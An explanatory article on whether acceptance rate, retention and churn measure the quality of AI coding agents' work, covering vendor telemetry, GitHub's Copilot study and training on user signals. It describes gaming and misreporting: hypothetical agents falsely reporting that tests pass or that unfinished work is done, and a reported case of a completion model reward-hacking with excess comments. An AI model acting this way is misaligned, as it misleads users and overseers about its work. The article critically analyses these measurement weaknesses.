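# Acceptance rates, code retention and churn as measures of the quality of AI coding agents' work

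## What acceptance, retention and churn measure

AI coding tools write and change program code for software developers. The simplest ones finish the line a developer is typing. A coding agent takes a task in plain language, edits files and runs commands over many steps, and then sends the user a work report, a message describing what it did, checked and finished. Companies that make or buy these tools want to know whether the work is good, but checking it by hand is slow. They therefore rely on passive measures such as acceptance rate, retention and churn, which software computes from ordinary user and repository activity without anyone checking whether the work is correct. Acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown to a developer that the developer takes into the file. Retention is the share of accepted or committed AI-written code that is still unchanged after a stated time. Churn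 is the share of new or changed lines that somebody reverts or rewrites within a short window, usually two weeks.

### From a keystroke to a merged change

When a developer pauses at a suitable point, a code completion tool sends the surrounding code to a language model, and the editor shows the model's continuation at the cursor. The developer presses a key to accept the suggestion or dismisses it by continuing to type. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot logged during this process. Copilot recorded each opportunity (a moment when a suggestion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word), each suggestion shown, and each suggestion accepted, with its length in characters. It then checked whether the accepted text was still there after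 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds.

An agent session produces a longer record. After the user writes a request, the agent reads and edits files, runs commands such as the project's tests, and edits again after reading the output, until it stops and writes a report. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the logging guide for its agent Claude Code, describes one event for each decision to permit or refuse a tool call (a single action such as editing a file), another for the call's result, and running counts of lines added and removed, commits and pull requests. Research datasets keep more detail. For example, *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real agent sessions, contains every tool call in order, the code changes, and a record of whether the human or the agent wrote each piece of code.

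Until this point, the code is on only one machine. A commit saves a set of changes, with their author and time, in the project's version history. The developer pushes commits to the shared repository and usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review and either merge into the project or reject. The history records when each line is later changed, so anyone with access to it can compute retention and churn without the tool maker's help.

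The commit history doesn't reliably record whether a person or an AI wrote a line, so vendors try to work it out by matching. According to its *Usage Analytics*, Cursor stores a signature of each AI-written line and compares it with the lines in the same author's later commits. An automatic formatter that changes the spacing of a line can break the match. Anthropic compares the lines of a merged pull request with the output of Claude Code sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. It does not credit Claude Code with code that developers have rewritten by more than 20%. That cut-off is sensible for counting contributions, but it leaves a favorable sample for computing retention, because it excludes code that needed heavy repair before the merge.

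### The formulas and their gaps

Acceptance rate comes in three units:

- by suggestion: suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown
- by line: lines accepted ÷ lines shown
- by character: characters accepted ÷ characters shown

An acceptance rate can vary considerably with the unit counted. In a sample record in Cursor's documentation, users accept 89 of 132 proposed edits (67%) and 890 of 1,100 proposed lines (81%) in one day. The rate by line is higher because the edits users accepted were longer on average than the ones they refused. Counting by suggestion gives a closing bracket the same weight as a whole function, while counting by line or character lets a few long edits dominate.

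Makers also define the numerator and denominator of the acceptance rate differently. For its assistant Cody, Sourcegraph counts a suggestion as shown only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds or the user accepted it. Excluding the other suggestions shrinks the denominator and raises the rate. GitHub counts a click on the Copy button in the chat panel as an acceptance, but not a copy made with Ctrl+C. It therefore records an acceptance even when a developer clicks Copy to try a snippet somewhere else.

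Acceptance rate doesn't measure what happens to code after a developer accepts it. Anthropic's total of accepted lines, for example, doesn't subtract lines that are later deleted. Swarmia, which sells engineering analytics, warns that an engineer might accept 200 lines while producing a pull request of only 10.

Retention picks up where acceptance stops:

- retention at time t = AI-written lines still unchanged at time t ÷ AI-written lines at the start

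"The start" may be the moment of acceptance, the commit or the merge, and a retention figure means little unless it comes with both that starting point and the value of t. Ziegler and colleagues measured retention for up to ten minutes and counted whole suggestions instead of lines. They also used a looser measure that allows small edits if the Levenshtein distance, which counts single-character changes, is under 33%. Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, extends the same idea to months of repository history. Over those months, the definition of a change matters, because some updates alter a line that had nothing wrong with it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) gives renamings as an example.

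The formula doesn't account for why a line changed or stayed. A line may last because it is correct, because no user has yet reached the case where it fails, or because the only person who understood the file has left the company. Companies also delete good code when they drop the feature it served.

Churn turns the question round:

- two-week churn = lines reverted or substantially revised within 14 days ÷ all new or changed lines in the period

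This follows the definition that Harding and Kloster (2024) used in *Coding on Copilot* for the analytics firm GitClear, which counts time from when the author pushes the line to the repository. Other definitions count from the merge. minware's *Code Churn* counts lines removed within 14 days of merging into the main branch, and LinearB allows three weeks from the first merge. Counting from the merge misses all the rewriting that reviewers ask for beforehand.

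Harding and Kloster interpret churn as changes that were "either incomplete or erroneous" when the author pushed them. That seems too strong, because planned follow-up commits and changes in a customer's requirements also produce churn. Their denominator includes both human and AI lines, so the figure describes a repository, and it can describe a tool only if the lines are separated by origin. If churn and retention are measured on the same lines, from the same starting point and with the same definition of a change, two-week churn is 100% minus two-week retention, so showing both on a dashboard adds no information.

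### An example with 1,000 suggestions

Suppose a tool shows a team 1,000 suggestions and the developers accept 300 of them, totaling 1,800 lines. For simplicity, assume that they push all 1,800 lines the same day, that the project gets no other new code, and that any edit counts as a change. Two weeks later, 1,620 lines are unchanged and the team has rewritten or deleted the other 180.

- Acceptance rate by suggestion: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%
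- Retention at two weeks: 1,620 ÷ 1,800 = 90%
- Two-week churn: 180 ÷ 1,800 = 10%

(Acceptance by line needs one more number. If the 700 refused suggestions held 2,700 lines, it is 1,800 ÷ 4,500, or 40%.)

Suppose 90 of the 1,620 kept lines round invoice totals wrongly, but only for foreign currencies, and no foreign customer has ordered anything yet. Acceptance, retention and churn are still 30%, 90% and 10%, the same as if every kept line were correct, because nobody has noticed the fault and so nobody has acted on it.

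If a developer finds the rounding error on day 10 and rewrites the 90 lines, retention falls to 1,530 ÷ 1,800, or 85%, and churn rises to 15%. Both measures get worse even though the software has improved. If the developer finds the error on day 20 instead, the two-week figures don't change, and only a retention figure with a longer t reflects the fix.

If F of N AI-written lines are faulty at the start, and someone notices and changes a share d of those faulty lines by time t, the faults lower retention by d × F ÷ N. When d is zero, they don't lower retention at all, however large F is. High retention can therefore reflect either few faults or slow discovery, and distinguishing the two requires separate information about how long people take to notice faults.

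### Which parts of quality the measures can reflect

"Quality" here covers several properties, and work can have some without the others. Code is correct if it gives the right result on the inputs it will receive, secure if an attacker cannot misuse it, and maintainable if other people can later understand and change it without breaking it. Code with all three properties may still not be what the user asked for. An agent's quality also depends on whether its report of the work is true. The table shows how much of each property acceptance, retention and churn could reflect even if record-keeping were perfect.

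| Property of the work | Acceptance rate | Retention and churn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Only faults the developer spots when deciding | Only faults that someone notices and repairs inside the window |
| Secure | The same, and weaknesses are often hard to see by reading | Only if a scan, a reviewer or an attack exposes the weakness in time |
| Maintainable | Whether the code looks readable | Ambiguous: people rewrite bad code, but they also leave it alone for fear of breaking it |
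| What the user asked for | Fairly direct, if the user reads the code | Partly: users replace what they did not want, if they find it |
| Truthfully reported | No, and a false report can raise the rate | Only if someone discovers the falsehood and then edits the lines |

GitHub presents acceptance rate as a way to learn whether suggestions are "relevant and trusted". "Trusted" is about the right word, since it describes the developer's state of mind. The essay *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* says more bluntly that acceptance shows the code looked plausible enough for someone to press Tab. Plausible code is often correct, particularly when an experienced developer is reading a single line, so the rate can provide some information about correctness. Experiments are needed to determine how much.

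A latent defect is a fault in the code that has not yet caused a failure anyone has noticed. The 90 lines of invoice rounding are latent defects until day 10. A latent defect has prompted no repair, so it cannot lower retention or raise churn.

A false completion claim is a statement in a work report that a task is done or works when the agent's own records or the result do not support it. For example, an agent might report that all tests pass when its command log shows that it never ran them. That claim is false even if the code has no defects. An agent can also run the tests, truthfully report that they pass, and still leave a defect that the tests do not cover.

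Passive measures also don't detect missing work. Suppose a user asks for input checks on five web forms, and the agent adds them to four but reports all five done. The agent wrote no code for the fifth check, so there is nothing to retain or churn. If the user finds the gap a month later and writes the check by hand, those lines enter the history as new human code, and the agent's retention stays at 100%.

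### What changed with agents

When developers accepted a one-line completion, they were judging text they had just had the chance to read in full. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent does not follow this "suggest then accept" flow and often edits several files without the user explicitly accepting anything. A sample record there shows 345 code-generation events, 2,342 lines added, 947 deleted, and zero acceptances. The old formula would give this record an acceptance rate of 0%, even though all the code had gone into the files. The rate by line would be undefined, because the record has zero suggested lines. Copilot's command-line tool also always reported zero suggested lines until the change that GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced in July 2026. Newer versions of that tool also stopped counting the same edit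 twice, once as suggested and once as accepted, so a trend line that spans the update partly reflects the change in counting.

Counting accepts in Claude Code's logs can overstate how many edits users approved individually. The log can record an edit as "accept" when the user's settings allowed it automatically, without a prompt. If a user approves one edit and grants permission for the rest of the session, and the agent then makes 40 more, the log contains 41 accepts from one human decision. A separate field records the source of each decision, so analysts can filter out the automatic ones. Even a deliberate approval is only permission to make an edit, given before the edit is in the file and before the agent has tested it.

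Developers accept a code completion with a keypress. With an agent, the comparable decision comes at the end of the session, when the developer chooses whether to keep, commit or merge a whole change, which may run to hundreds of lines across a dozen files. Unlike a completion, the change comes with the agent's report, and the developer often approves it based on that report, with no more than a glance at the code. A false report can therefore lead a developer to approve a change they would have rejected based on the code alone.

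This is hard to detect from the usual logs. Claude Code's exported telemetry redacts the text of the agent's messages unless an administrator enables it. *Agent Metrics*, from the editor maker Zed, describes a log that records which edits users accepted or rejected and how many lines they involved, but not the content of the prompts. Privacy is a good reason for both choices, but nobody can test a completion claim without the agent's report and the commands it is based on, or judge whether code is what the user asked for without the request.

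*Coding throughput as a measure of productivity* (Thoughtworks, 2026) proposes measuring first-pass acceptance, which is how often AI output can go into use with minimal rework. This fits whole changes better than counting the keypresses that accept suggestions, and it is a stricter standard. It still depends on someone having found what needed repair.

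## Acceptance rates compared with developers' own judgements

Acceptance rate is older than coding agents, and it became popular partly because other ways of judging code completion tools had problems. Researchers often tested a model offline by deleting a piece of existing code, asking the model to fill the gap, and comparing the result with the original. This works for a single method name, but there are many correct ways to write a ten-line completion. Offline tests could also overstate how well a tool worked in practice. Ziegler and colleagues cite one system that had the correct method among its top five suggestions 90% of the time offline, but only 70% of the time with real users. Counting the completions that users accept avoids both problems and requires no labelling. IntelliCode Compose, an earlier completion tool from Microsoft, had an acceptance rate of 10%, reported as a "click-through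 rate".

Companies began using acceptance rates after GitHub released Copilot in 2021. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article on how the measure spread, GitLab's chief technology officer Sabrina Farmer describes it as a measure of engagement, since a company paying for the tool wants to know how many people use it. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog adds that the rate is easy to record, and that early on "any signal is better than none". GitHub's 2022 study then gave companies some evidence that the rate tracked something they cared about.

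### GitHub's survey of Copilot users

Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, emailed a survey to 17,420 people in Copilot's free technical preview. They matched 2,047 replies to the respondents' usage logs over four weeks. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a productivity score and correlated it with each usage measure. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

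Users accepted 27% of the suggestions Copilot showed them. The table gives averages across users, which is why its acceptance rate is slightly different.

| Usage measure | Average across users | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, by suggestion | 26% | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 64% | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 120 seconds | 56% | 0.04 |
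| Unchanged after 300 seconds | 51% | 0.02 |
| Unchanged after 600 seconds | 46% | 0.00 |
| Mostly unchanged after 600 seconds | 76% | 0.04 |
| Accepted characters per opportunity | 2.14 | 0.19 |

Acceptance rate had the highest correlation of all the measures, but 0.24 is low. Its square is about 0.06, so acceptance rate accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in how productive people said they were. The researchers point out that a large share of the variation is unexplained. GitHub's *Research*, the blog post that summarized the study for a wider audience, is less precise. One of its headings omits the word "perceived" and states that using Copilot "correlates with improved developer productivity".

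Ziegler and colleagues were surprised to find that persistence, their name for retention over these few minutes, had almost no relationship with the score. It also added nothing significant once acceptance rate was in the model. They had reasoned that a suggestion someone accepts and then deletes wastes both the time spent reading it and the time spent removing it. Their explanation for the result is that a rough draft can help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

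Selection could be another reason, because persistence only covers suggestions that the developer accepted. A developer who accepts three one-line suggestions a day that need no changes scores close to 100%, while one who accepts large drafts and reworks them scores much lower but may well be getting more help.

### Why feeling productive isn't evidence of correct code

Nobody in this study checked whether the accepted code worked. Only one of the 12 statements was about the quality of the code (that it was better than what the respondent would have written without Copilot), and that statement is also an opinion.

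Each developer also supplied both measures in the correlation, acceptance and perceived productivity. A developer who overlooks a bug in a suggestion will accept it and may then sincerely report that Copilot saved time, which raises both measures even though the accepted code is faulty.

Developers may accept code that they know is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues cite a survey about translating code between programming languages, in which developers tolerated erroneous suggestions and sometimes valued them. If a developer knowingly accepts a wrong draft because fixing it is quicker than starting from scratch, the acceptance is a fair measure of the draft's usefulness but not of its correctness.

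Perceived productivity may not be a good guide to speed. An experiment with 25 participants, which the study also cites, found that Copilot had no measurable effect on how long tasks took, despite clearly positive feedback.

### What predicts an acceptance

Acceptance rates seem to depend on more than the code. In the 2022 data, the rate among users in the United States was 21.2% during working hours, about 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, with the same model throughout. The hour itself mattered very little. Part of the difference was between users, and users also accepted fewer suggestions when they coded outside their usual times.

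Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had much more detailed records for *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. Their six months of logs from a large technology company covered 113 developers on 12 projects and about 66,000 suggestions (66,329 in the abstract, 66,239 in the body). They compared accepted and rejected suggestions on three groups of features: the developer's habits over the previous seven days, the project's history over the same period, and the circumstances of the individual suggestion.

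The clearest differences were that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had recently accepted many others, in projects where acceptance was already common, and to follow longer pauses between suggestions. Among the features of the individual suggestion, only the editor version made a notable difference. Its length, its similarity to the preceding code, the time of day and the time the model took to produce it did not.

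Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers will wait for suggestions that are longer and better. Their evidence is weak because it comes from averages for developers and projects over the past week, and the length and delay of the individual suggestion on the screen showed no such effect.

The researchers then trained a small neural network on 12 of the features to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. It was right 97.3% of the time. The published error rates imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten in the test period, so a program that always predicted refusal would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and refusals, where guessing gets 50%, the network still reached 92.2%. Removing the editor version lowered its accuracy on this balanced set by 9.6 percentage points, and removing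 the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by 3.9.

So a program can predict most acceptances without reading the suggested code. Developers may still be responding to quality, because the predictors may partly reflect it. The company told the researchers that newer editor versions generally came with newer models, so the version may indicate how good the suggestions were. Acceptance was nevertheless higher on the older versions, which the company attributed to the model having fallen behind newer libraries. A developer's past rate may also reflect a kind of work that the tool handles well. The logs had no measure of correctness that could separate these explanations. Whatever the explanation, the acceptance rate on a company's dashboard can change because different people are using the tool.

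Jiang and colleagues want to use the network as a filter that hides suggestions the developer would probably refuse. Developers would benefit from fewer interruptions, but the filter would also raise the acceptance rate without improving the underlying model. If developers' decisions stayed the same, it would show about 1,270 of the 13,248 suggestions in the test data, and the acceptance rate would rise from about 10% to 86%. Developers would accept about 170 fewer suggestions than before.

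### Characters per opportunity

A company can raise its acceptance rate without making its suggestions more useful. *Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See*, a post from the AI coding assistant company Codeium, claims that Codeium could get close to 100% acceptance overnight by suggesting only the semicolons at the ends of Java lines. The post is signed only "Matt" and is now on the website of the coding agent Devin. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned of another trick, cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. If users accept 3 of 10 suggestions, halving them produces 6 acceptances out of 13, which raises the rate from 30% to 46% even though the same code ends up in the file.

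Codeium's alternative was characters per opportunity. Nick's *The Golden Metrics* defines an opportunity as any editor action, such as typing or deleting a character, after which the tool could make a suggestion. The measure is the product of five factors, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. In the table, a token is a short chunk of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Factor | How to compute it | Example |
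|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | attempts ÷ opportunities | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Feedback rate | suggestions shown ÷ attempts | 300 ÷ 900 = 33% |
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |
| Tokens per acceptance | accepted tokens ÷ suggestions accepted | 450 ÷ 90 = 5 |
| Characters per token | accepted characters ÷ accepted tokens | 1,800 ÷ 450 = 4 |

Multiplying the five gives 1.8. Everything in the middle cancels, so the measure is simply accepted characters ÷ opportunities, or 1,800 ÷ 1,000.

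The separate factors can still help show where a tool falls short. Nick accuses GitHub Copilot of holding suggestions back (low attempt and feedback rates), Sourcegraph's Cody of responding so slowly that the developer has already continued typing (low feedback rate), and Tabnine of cutting suggestions off at the end of the line (few tokens per acceptance). Nick also alleges that no rival offered completions in the middle of a line. Mid-line completions make up about a third of opportunities, and users accept them less often, so leaving them out raises the acceptance rate. All of these claims come from a competitor, whose post contains no measurements of the other tools.

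Codeium's account of its own testing is more convincing. The company tried a completion model that was 60% larger, and the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points. But the larger model was slower, so fewer suggestions arrived in time, and characters per opportunity fell. The engineers had to speed the model up before the change was worth making, although judged by acceptance rate alone it was already an improvement.

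Measuring characters per opportunity prevents the tricks described so far. If the tool in the table showed only 50 semicolons and users accepted them all, its acceptance rate would be 100%, but its characters per opportunity would drop from 1.8 to 0.05. Splitting each suggestion in two wouldn't help either, because the number of characters would stay the same.

A model can raise the number by being wordy, for instance by writing a comment above every function or 20 lines where 5 would do, so Nick's claim that nobody can game it goes too far. If the developer accepts the 20 lines and deletes 15 of them a minute later, all 20 still count. Nick knows that people edit and delete accepted text, but deliberately leaves those edits out because the measure is meant for benchmarking the assistant. A companion measure, the percentage of newly committed code that came from the AI (44.6% for Codeium),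 accounts for text deleted before the commit. GitHub later counted accepted characters that developers also retained.

The score also depends on its denominator, the number of opportunities, which vendors count differently. GitHub counted an opportunity only where its software judged a completion appropriate, while Codeium counted every editing action. The average of 2.14 for Copilot users in GitHub's 2022 data is therefore not directly comparable with the overall score of 1.27 that Codeium reported. A vendor can improve its score by being stricter about what counts as an opportunity.

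Nick calls characters per opportunity "real value" and acceptance rate "perceived value", because people get a small thrill from pressing Tab. That fits the 2022 correlations, where acceptance rate correlated more strongly with what people felt (0.24) than accepted characters per opportunity did (0.19). But characters per opportunity scores a long suggestion with a bug higher than a short one without, and Codeium offers no independent measure of real value, such as finished tasks or passing tests, to show that it is the better metric.

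### The dispute over using the rate

Laura Tacho, then chief technology officer of DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, argued in July 2025 that acceptance rate had outlived its purpose. In DX's *AI acceptance rate*, Tacho calls it the new "lines of code" because it is easy to measure, easy to misuse, and largely irrelevant to what a business gets out of a team. When the tools were new, companies needed to know whether they worked at all, and an acceptance rate near zero would have shown that they didn't. Companies now want to know how well the tools work and for whom, so Tacho recommends looking at delivery speed, quality and developer experience instead. DX has an interest in this argument because it sells that kind of measurement. It also still shows customers the acceptance rate, which DX's *GitHub Copilot adoption* lists separately for chat and for completions.

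In the LeadDev article, Arbel worries that if managers set targets for acceptance rates, developers who feel pressed to accept more will do so to look productive, and the rate will then mostly measure compliance.

Farmer defends acceptance rate as the only number that allows an "apples to apples" comparison between tools, but concedes that it depends on developers' biases. Matt at Codeium calls such comparisons meaningless, but considers the rate "totally valid" for tracking one product over time if nothing else changes. Ziegler and colleagues likewise recommend it for comparing small changes to a model.

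The published acceptance rates support Matt over Farmer, at least when they come from different companies. IntelliCode Compose had a rate of 10%, and the Copilot preview had 27%. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a rate of about one-third for Copilot at ZoomInfo. The users, the work and the rules for showing a suggestion all differ, so nobody can rank the tools from these numbers.

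Farmer's comparison is much more reasonable if the same developers use both tools on similar work, with the same rules for when a suggestion appears. Jiang and colleagues' results support using the same developers, because a developer's own habits predict so much of the outcome. Tacho also accepts that the acceptance rate has a role in evaluating tools. The remaining disagreement is about putting the rate on a permanent dashboard and reading it as a measure of productivity or quality.

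Comparing acceptance rates within a single product can still mislead. *The Pulse*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, includes figures from the coding tool Cursor that show higher acceptance rates for more expensive models. The most likely reason is that those models write better code. But if users choose the model themselves, they may also save the expensive one for certain tasks, or trust its output more because they paid more for it. Assigning models at random would settle whether users' choices explain the difference. Even then, the model with the highest acceptance rate would be the one whose output developers prefer, which is worth knowing, but its code may not have the fewest faults.

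### What vendors' dashboards report in 2026

The main vendors still report acceptance rates, and several recommend drawing broad conclusions from them. GitHub tells managers that steady daily use with a rising acceptance rate "indicates growing trust and value". JetBrains' guide to its code editors' analytics, *AI activity and impact*, presents the rate as an indication of "general quality", relevance and trust. Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* advises checking whether teams find the suggestions valuable and, if the rate is low, considering training people to write better prompts. Training might help, but a low rate can also mean that careful developers are refusing bad edits, in which case training them to accept more would be a mistake.

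The table shows what each vendor documents. Cursor is now called Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reported in December in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

| Tool | Completions | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Suggestions shown and accepted, with an acceptance rate | Lines added and deleted; pull requests opened and merged by its cloud agent |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Not applicable | Acceptance rate for file edits; lines accepted; merged pull requests containing its code |
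| JetBrains editors | Lines shown and accepted, with an acceptance rate | Lines generated and accepted, with an acceptance rate |
| Cursor (now Grok Build) | Suggestions shown and accepted | Amount of code suggested and accepted; share of committed lines; pull requests opened and merged by its cloud agents |

None of the four lists a field for whether accepted code passed its tests.

"Accepted" can mean different things for different agents on the same chart. JetBrains counts every line from its own agent, Junie, or from OpenAI's Codex as accepted unless the user clicks a rollback button. For Anthropic's Claude Agent, it counts lines only once the user accepts them. Suppose each agent writes 500 lines and the user neither accepts them nor rolls them back. Junie and Codex each have 500 accepted lines, while Claude Agent has none so far. If the user later deletes 200 of Junie's lines by hand,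 Junie's acceptance rate is still 100%, because JetBrains' list of rollbacks doesn't include manual edits.

GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) calls the dashboard that covers agent edits a "directional measure" of output, which is a fair label for a count of lines. Companies can use a separate telemetry export to see whether a user accepted or rejected an agent's edit.

GitHub has also started to judge heavier use of Copilot by merged pull requests. Its "adoption multiplier" divides the number merged per engaged user by the number merged per passive user, so averages of 20 and 10 a month give a multiplier of 2. GitHub presents this as the relative impact of deeper adoption. But developers who already merge a lot of work may be the first to take up new tools, in which case the multiplier would be above 1 even if Copilot had not helped them.

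## What happens when assistants are tuned to raise acceptance and retention

Vendors also use acceptance and retention to change their products. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a tool to different groups of users at the same time and keeps the version with better acceptance or retention. Reinforcement learning scores a model's actions with a number called a reward and makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the reward depends on whether users accept or keep code, training pushes the model to raise the same measure the company uses to judge it.

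### Hiding the suggestions people would refuse

Some vendors already hide suggestions that developers would probably reject, as Jiang and colleagues proposed. GitHub (2023) added a small model to Copilot's editor extension that used context, such as whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, to decide whether to show the next one. GitHub reported 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions and a higher acceptance rate. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* attributes a 6% relative rise in acceptance rate to better filtering.

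Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when hiding a suggestion saves time. Showing it costs the developer the wait and the time to read it. If the developer accepts, they spend some time editing it instead of writing the code from scratch. So a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is above

- (reading time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time)

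If there is no wait, reading takes 3 seconds, writing takes 20 and editing takes 8, the threshold is 3 ÷ (20 − 8), or 25%. The formula assumes that the code works once the developer has edited it, so it leaves out any faults the developer misses.

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict the times well, so they trained a program to predict acceptance alone, using two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. They then tested the effect of hiding the suggestions least likely to be accepted. In one setting, the program would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and developers had rejected 91.3% of those. They calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect that this is an overestimate.

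It is, partly because the formula subtracts too few acceptances. For every 100 suggestions shown, the hidden ones include 4.6 that developers had accepted, but the formula subtracts only 4.6% of the 22.5 acceptances, which is about 1. Subtracting all 4.6 leaves 17.9 acceptances out of 47.1 suggestions, or 38%. That is still a large rise with the same model writing the code, and developers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had wanted. A gentler setting, which hid 25.3% of all suggestions, would have hidden only about 6% of the wanted ones and raised the rate to about 28%.

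A filter like this can also hide correct code, because a busy programmer may refuse a good suggestion. In a smaller dataset from 21 programmers, adding what each person was doing at the time, such as reading documentation, raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62% to 84%.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used a model trained on acceptances to pick the best version. Ideally, it would pick the complete solution. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the version it picked ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. This is probably because the first line of a suggestion is more often right than the whole suggestion. Copilot's tendency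 to show short suggestions may also have contributed, since the model was trained only on those.

### How Cursor trains Tab

Cursor's completion model, Tab, learns when to show no suggestion, without a separate filter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains the method. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which produces over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.

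If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

- 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that it is accepted, is above 25%. A model that maximizes its reward will therefore show a suggestion only above that threshold. Cursor doesn't have to program the threshold separately and can move it by changing the rewards. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

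The model's choices are partly random. After each batch of user decisions, a training algorithm makes the rewarded choices more likely and the penalized ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for choices that the current version made, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can update the model again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests was the same, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. Users had fewer distractions. The suggestions may also have been longer or better, but the 28% increase doesn't show that.

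### GitHub's next edit suggestions

The same multiplication is useful for GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the next change a developer will want to make, including to existing code. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, but it became too cautious and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show finished changes, but not the intermediate steps or the moments when the code should be left alone. GitHub then trained the model on editing sessions recorded from internal volunteers, which worked much better.

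For later versions, GitHub added reinforcement learning. A large reasoning model sets the reward by grading each suggestion for correctness and for how easy the change is to read on screen. GitHub then uses users' acceptances in A/B tests to decide which version to release. The table compares each of three releases with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the first two changes.

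| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions users hid | Accepted suggestions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The April release was the only one after which developers accepted noticeably more suggestions, though it was the weakest by acceptance rate because it also showed more of them. The May release was meant to show fewer suggestions, in response to complaints that the tool interrupted people too often. The November release was also faster, and GitHub says its suggestions were better. That may well be true, but the acceptance rate can rise either because suggestions improve or because the tool shows fewer weak ones.

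### Why GitHub added retained characters

GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, as Mozannar and colleagues had predicted. GitHub therefore began to optimize for accepted and retained characters, speed and other measures as well. Its custom completion model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and reduced delay by 35%.

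GitHub interprets the 20% increase as more of each suggestion staying in the final code. But the measure counts characters, so it also rises if users accept more suggestions or longer ones. If the number of suggestions shown stayed the same, the higher acceptance rate would account for a 12% increase, and length and retention together would account for only about 7% more (1.20 ÷ 1.12). The shorter delay could also have contributed, as Codeium's test of a slower model suggests.

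Rewarding longer completions led an early version of the model to add too many comments. GitHub calls this "reward hacking", which is when a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. GitHub then penalized unnecessary comments. So the earlier worry that a wordy model could inflate a character count was justified, at least during training.

GitHub also ran checks that don't depend on what users accept. It inserted completions into real repositories and measured how often the code built and passed its tests, had another model grade the completions, and asked experts in particular programming languages for their opinions. These checks are a sensible response to the weaknesses of acceptance rate, but GitHub didn't publish how much the test results improved over the previous Copilot model, so readers can't compare that improvement with the 20% and the 12%.

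### Training Composer on live users

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, mostly learns from simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, plus smaller rewards for style and communication. The hard part to simulate is the user. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor also trains the agent on live use. Each cycle takes about five hours:

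1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts what the users did into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model accordingly.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

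According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, most use of user feedback is still offline, meaning developers extract it from old logs for a later round of training.

Cursor used A/B tests to measure the improvement in Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
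| Delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction but small. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the margins of error or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may come from the shorter delay, since a faster agent probably annoys people less even if its code is no better.

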